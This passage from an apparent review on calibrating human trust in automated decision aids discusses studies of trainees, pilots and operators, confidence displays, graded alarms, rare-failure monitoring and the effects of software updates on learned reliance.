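| Overall workload on NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 22 | 25 | No |
| Average response time | 8.8 seconds | 7.3 seconds | Yes |
| Time to acknowledge a gauge | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds | Yes |

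The first three results are from Watkins and colleagues, and the last is from Schreck and colleagues. The veto made students faster but more pressed for time, perhaps because they had to track how long they had to object. Trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Trust averaged in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84, and Watkins and colleagues conclude that the students trusted the aid too little. This is doubtful because no point on the scale corresponds to an aid that is right 92% of the time. One of the 12 questionnaire statements is "I am familiar with the system", which a newcomer should rate low however good the aid is. The researchers also measured performance by response time, not by whether students caught the two wrong evaluations, so the experiment provides evidence about trust and workload but little about calibration.

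Watkins and colleagues also report a follow-up with 31 students, 45 steps and six wrong evaluations. In the harder version, the aid highlighted a whole area of the control panel instead of the exact instrument. Trust again did not change significantly, but on steps that required watching a gauge for five minutes, the researchers' measure of reliance rose from 41% to 52%. This is another sign that demand can change reliance without changing trust, although the harder version raised mental demand only slightly and left overall workload unchanged.

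For checking steps, the follow-up's measure of "dependence on automation" is really a measure of accuracy. The researchers added the right evaluations that a student accepted to the wrong ones the student rejected, so a student who judged every evaluation correctly would score 100%. The 94% "dependence" on these steps therefore does not show that students followed the aid too readily.

None of these students had run a reactor, and there is little evidence from professionals. Watkins and colleagues do cite a 1999 Halden study in which operators' trust was inversely related to the automation's efficiency.

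### What pilots would leave to an assistant

The four pilots who tried Saunders and colleagues' engine shutdown assistant also helped to plan it, and their advice showed that their trust depended on the action. They were willing to let it work through the checklist, but thought that switching off an engine's master switch was too significant to leave to the assistant alone. They wanted it to announce any action that would affect the flight and to involve the pilot in the decision. They disliked its spoken commentary, which was meant to support trust but could mask other sounds in the cockpit, including warnings.

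If a pilot lets one of the assistant's countdowns run out, an observer cannot tell whether the pilot agreed with the action, was busy flying or had not noticed it. Saunders and colleagues leave the question of how their displays affect how much pilots rely on the assistant to further research. To measure this effect, researchers would have to make the assistant attempt some wrong actions and count how many the pilots stopped.

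### Ways to calibrate trust

Designers can try to improve calibration before the work starts or while the aid gives its advice. They can also try changing whether the operator or the aid decides first. These methods take different amounts of time. If checking one of the refinery aid's recommendations takes 30 seconds, checking all 100 takes 50 minutes.

Training can include failures of the aid. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Some experienced wrong diagnoses in training, while the others only heard that the aid could be wrong. The first group later looked at more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. The study measured checking directly, which avoids Moray's objection. However, the extra checking did not eliminate complacency.

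The kind of failure trainees experience also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar plant and tested them a week later. Those whose aid had missed faults in training were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. They had learned that the aid could miss faults, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose them. Training should therefore include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. This takes simulator time, but the only time it adds during an emergency is for the extra checks it encourages.

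An aid can also state its confidence in each recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots who flew approaches in icing conditions with an aid that identified where ice was forming. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy, and the others saw its current confidence. Those who saw the confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. This is stronger evidence about operators than Tatasciore and colleagues' finding of no overall effect among students, because the pilots were experienced and had to fly while using the aid.

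An aid's stated confidence can save operators time if it is accurate. Suppose the refinery aid marks 60 of its 100 recommendations as high confidence, and 59 of those are right. It marks the other 40 as low confidence, and 26 of those are right. Checking only the 40 low-confidence recommendations takes 20 minutes and covers 14 of the 15 errors. If the confidence ratings were unrelated to accuracy, the same 20 minutes would cover about six.

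Graded alarms apply the same idea to warnings, with one signal for a possible problem and another for a probable one. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people with graded alarms trusted them more, responded to them more often and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. When people could check alarms against the underlying data, doing so hurt performance on the second task only for those with ordinary alarms. But in Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots with a three-level traffic alert did no better than those with a two-level one. Graded alarms take almost no time to read, so they are worth trying even though the evidence is mixed, provided that operators do not ignore the lower grade.

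The most demanding method is to require operators to make their own judgement before they see the aid's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and several other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about food. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were simply shown explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The participants were members of the public working online, but the result fits the success of critiquing with blood bank technologists, who also had to decide before the system commented.

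If an operator needs 60 seconds to reach a judgement and 10 to review a recommendation, deciding before seeing the recommendation takes 70 seconds instead of 10. There is time for this when rerouting a flight an hour ahead, but not when an engine fails near V1. A designer could require operators to decide first only when stated confidence is low or the consequences are serious, or for a random sample of decisions to keep them in practice.

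### When the aid is almost always right

All of these methods are harder to apply when failures are rare. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) write in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* that operators are less likely to recognise a failure when automation is more reliable, and that a heavy load of other tasks further worsens monitoring.

Experience cannot calibrate an operator's trust in such an aid. Suppose an operator has seen 300 recommendations and no mistakes. An aid that is wrong once in 10,000 times would almost always produce that record, but an aid that is wrong once in 100 times would also produce it about 5% of the time. The operator therefore has little basis for telling the two aids apart, even though the second errs a hundred times as often.

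Constant checking is also hard to justify. If each check takes 20 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 10,000 times, the operator spends about 56 hours checking for each error the aid makes. Few people could stay alert through that, and most would have something more useful to do. Checking less may then be a sensible use of time rather than complacency.

Lee and See suggest that people can base their trust in an aid on its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do), as well as on its performance. An operator who has never seen the refinery aid fail can still learn that it assumes every pump is running. Suppose the aid makes 10 errors in 100,000 recommendations, and 9 of them occur on 200 occasions just after maintenance. Checking those 200 takes little more than an hour and covers nearly all the errors. The operator needs to know when the aid is likely to be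 wrong, which the average error rate does not show.

No single operator would see enough errors to find that pattern, so the manufacturer has to collect them from every plant that uses the aid. Simulator training can then reproduce the dangerous conditions. Instructors should also tell trainees the real failure rate, because trainees who see a failure every ten minutes may otherwise expect failures that often on the job and reject good advice. For errors nobody has foreseen, limiting the size and number of the aid's actions protects better than asking the operator to watch more carefully.

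### When the software changes

Operators who have learned an aid's weaknesses may lose the benefit when its software changes. Suppose all 15 of the refinery aid's errors occur among 20 cases in which a crew has isolated some equipment. An experienced operator checks those 20 cases, corrects the errors and accepts the other 80 recommendations, so no errors get through.

An update then raises the aid's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It fixes 13 of the old errors but introduces eight new ones during cold-weather startups, where the aid used to be right. The operator's habits have not changed, so they catch the two remaining old errors but accept all eight new ones, and the results are worse than before the update.

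Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed this effect in experiments in which people learned when to accept an AI's advice. They also proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. For the refinery update, this is 77 out of 85, or about 91%. Developers can raise the figure by penalising new errors more heavily when they train the next version, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

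Release notes that give only the new accuracy would encourage the refinery operator to trust the aid more just when habits formed with the old version have become unsafe. The notes should list the kinds of cases in which the advice has changed, and operators should practise some of them in the simulator before using the new version. The company could also reduce the aid's authority for a time after each update, for example by requiring approval for cuts that the aid could previously make alone. During that period, the company should compare the aid's recommendations with what the plant needed. It should not treat a high approval rate as proof that the update is safe, because operators who approve good advice all day may stop examining it.
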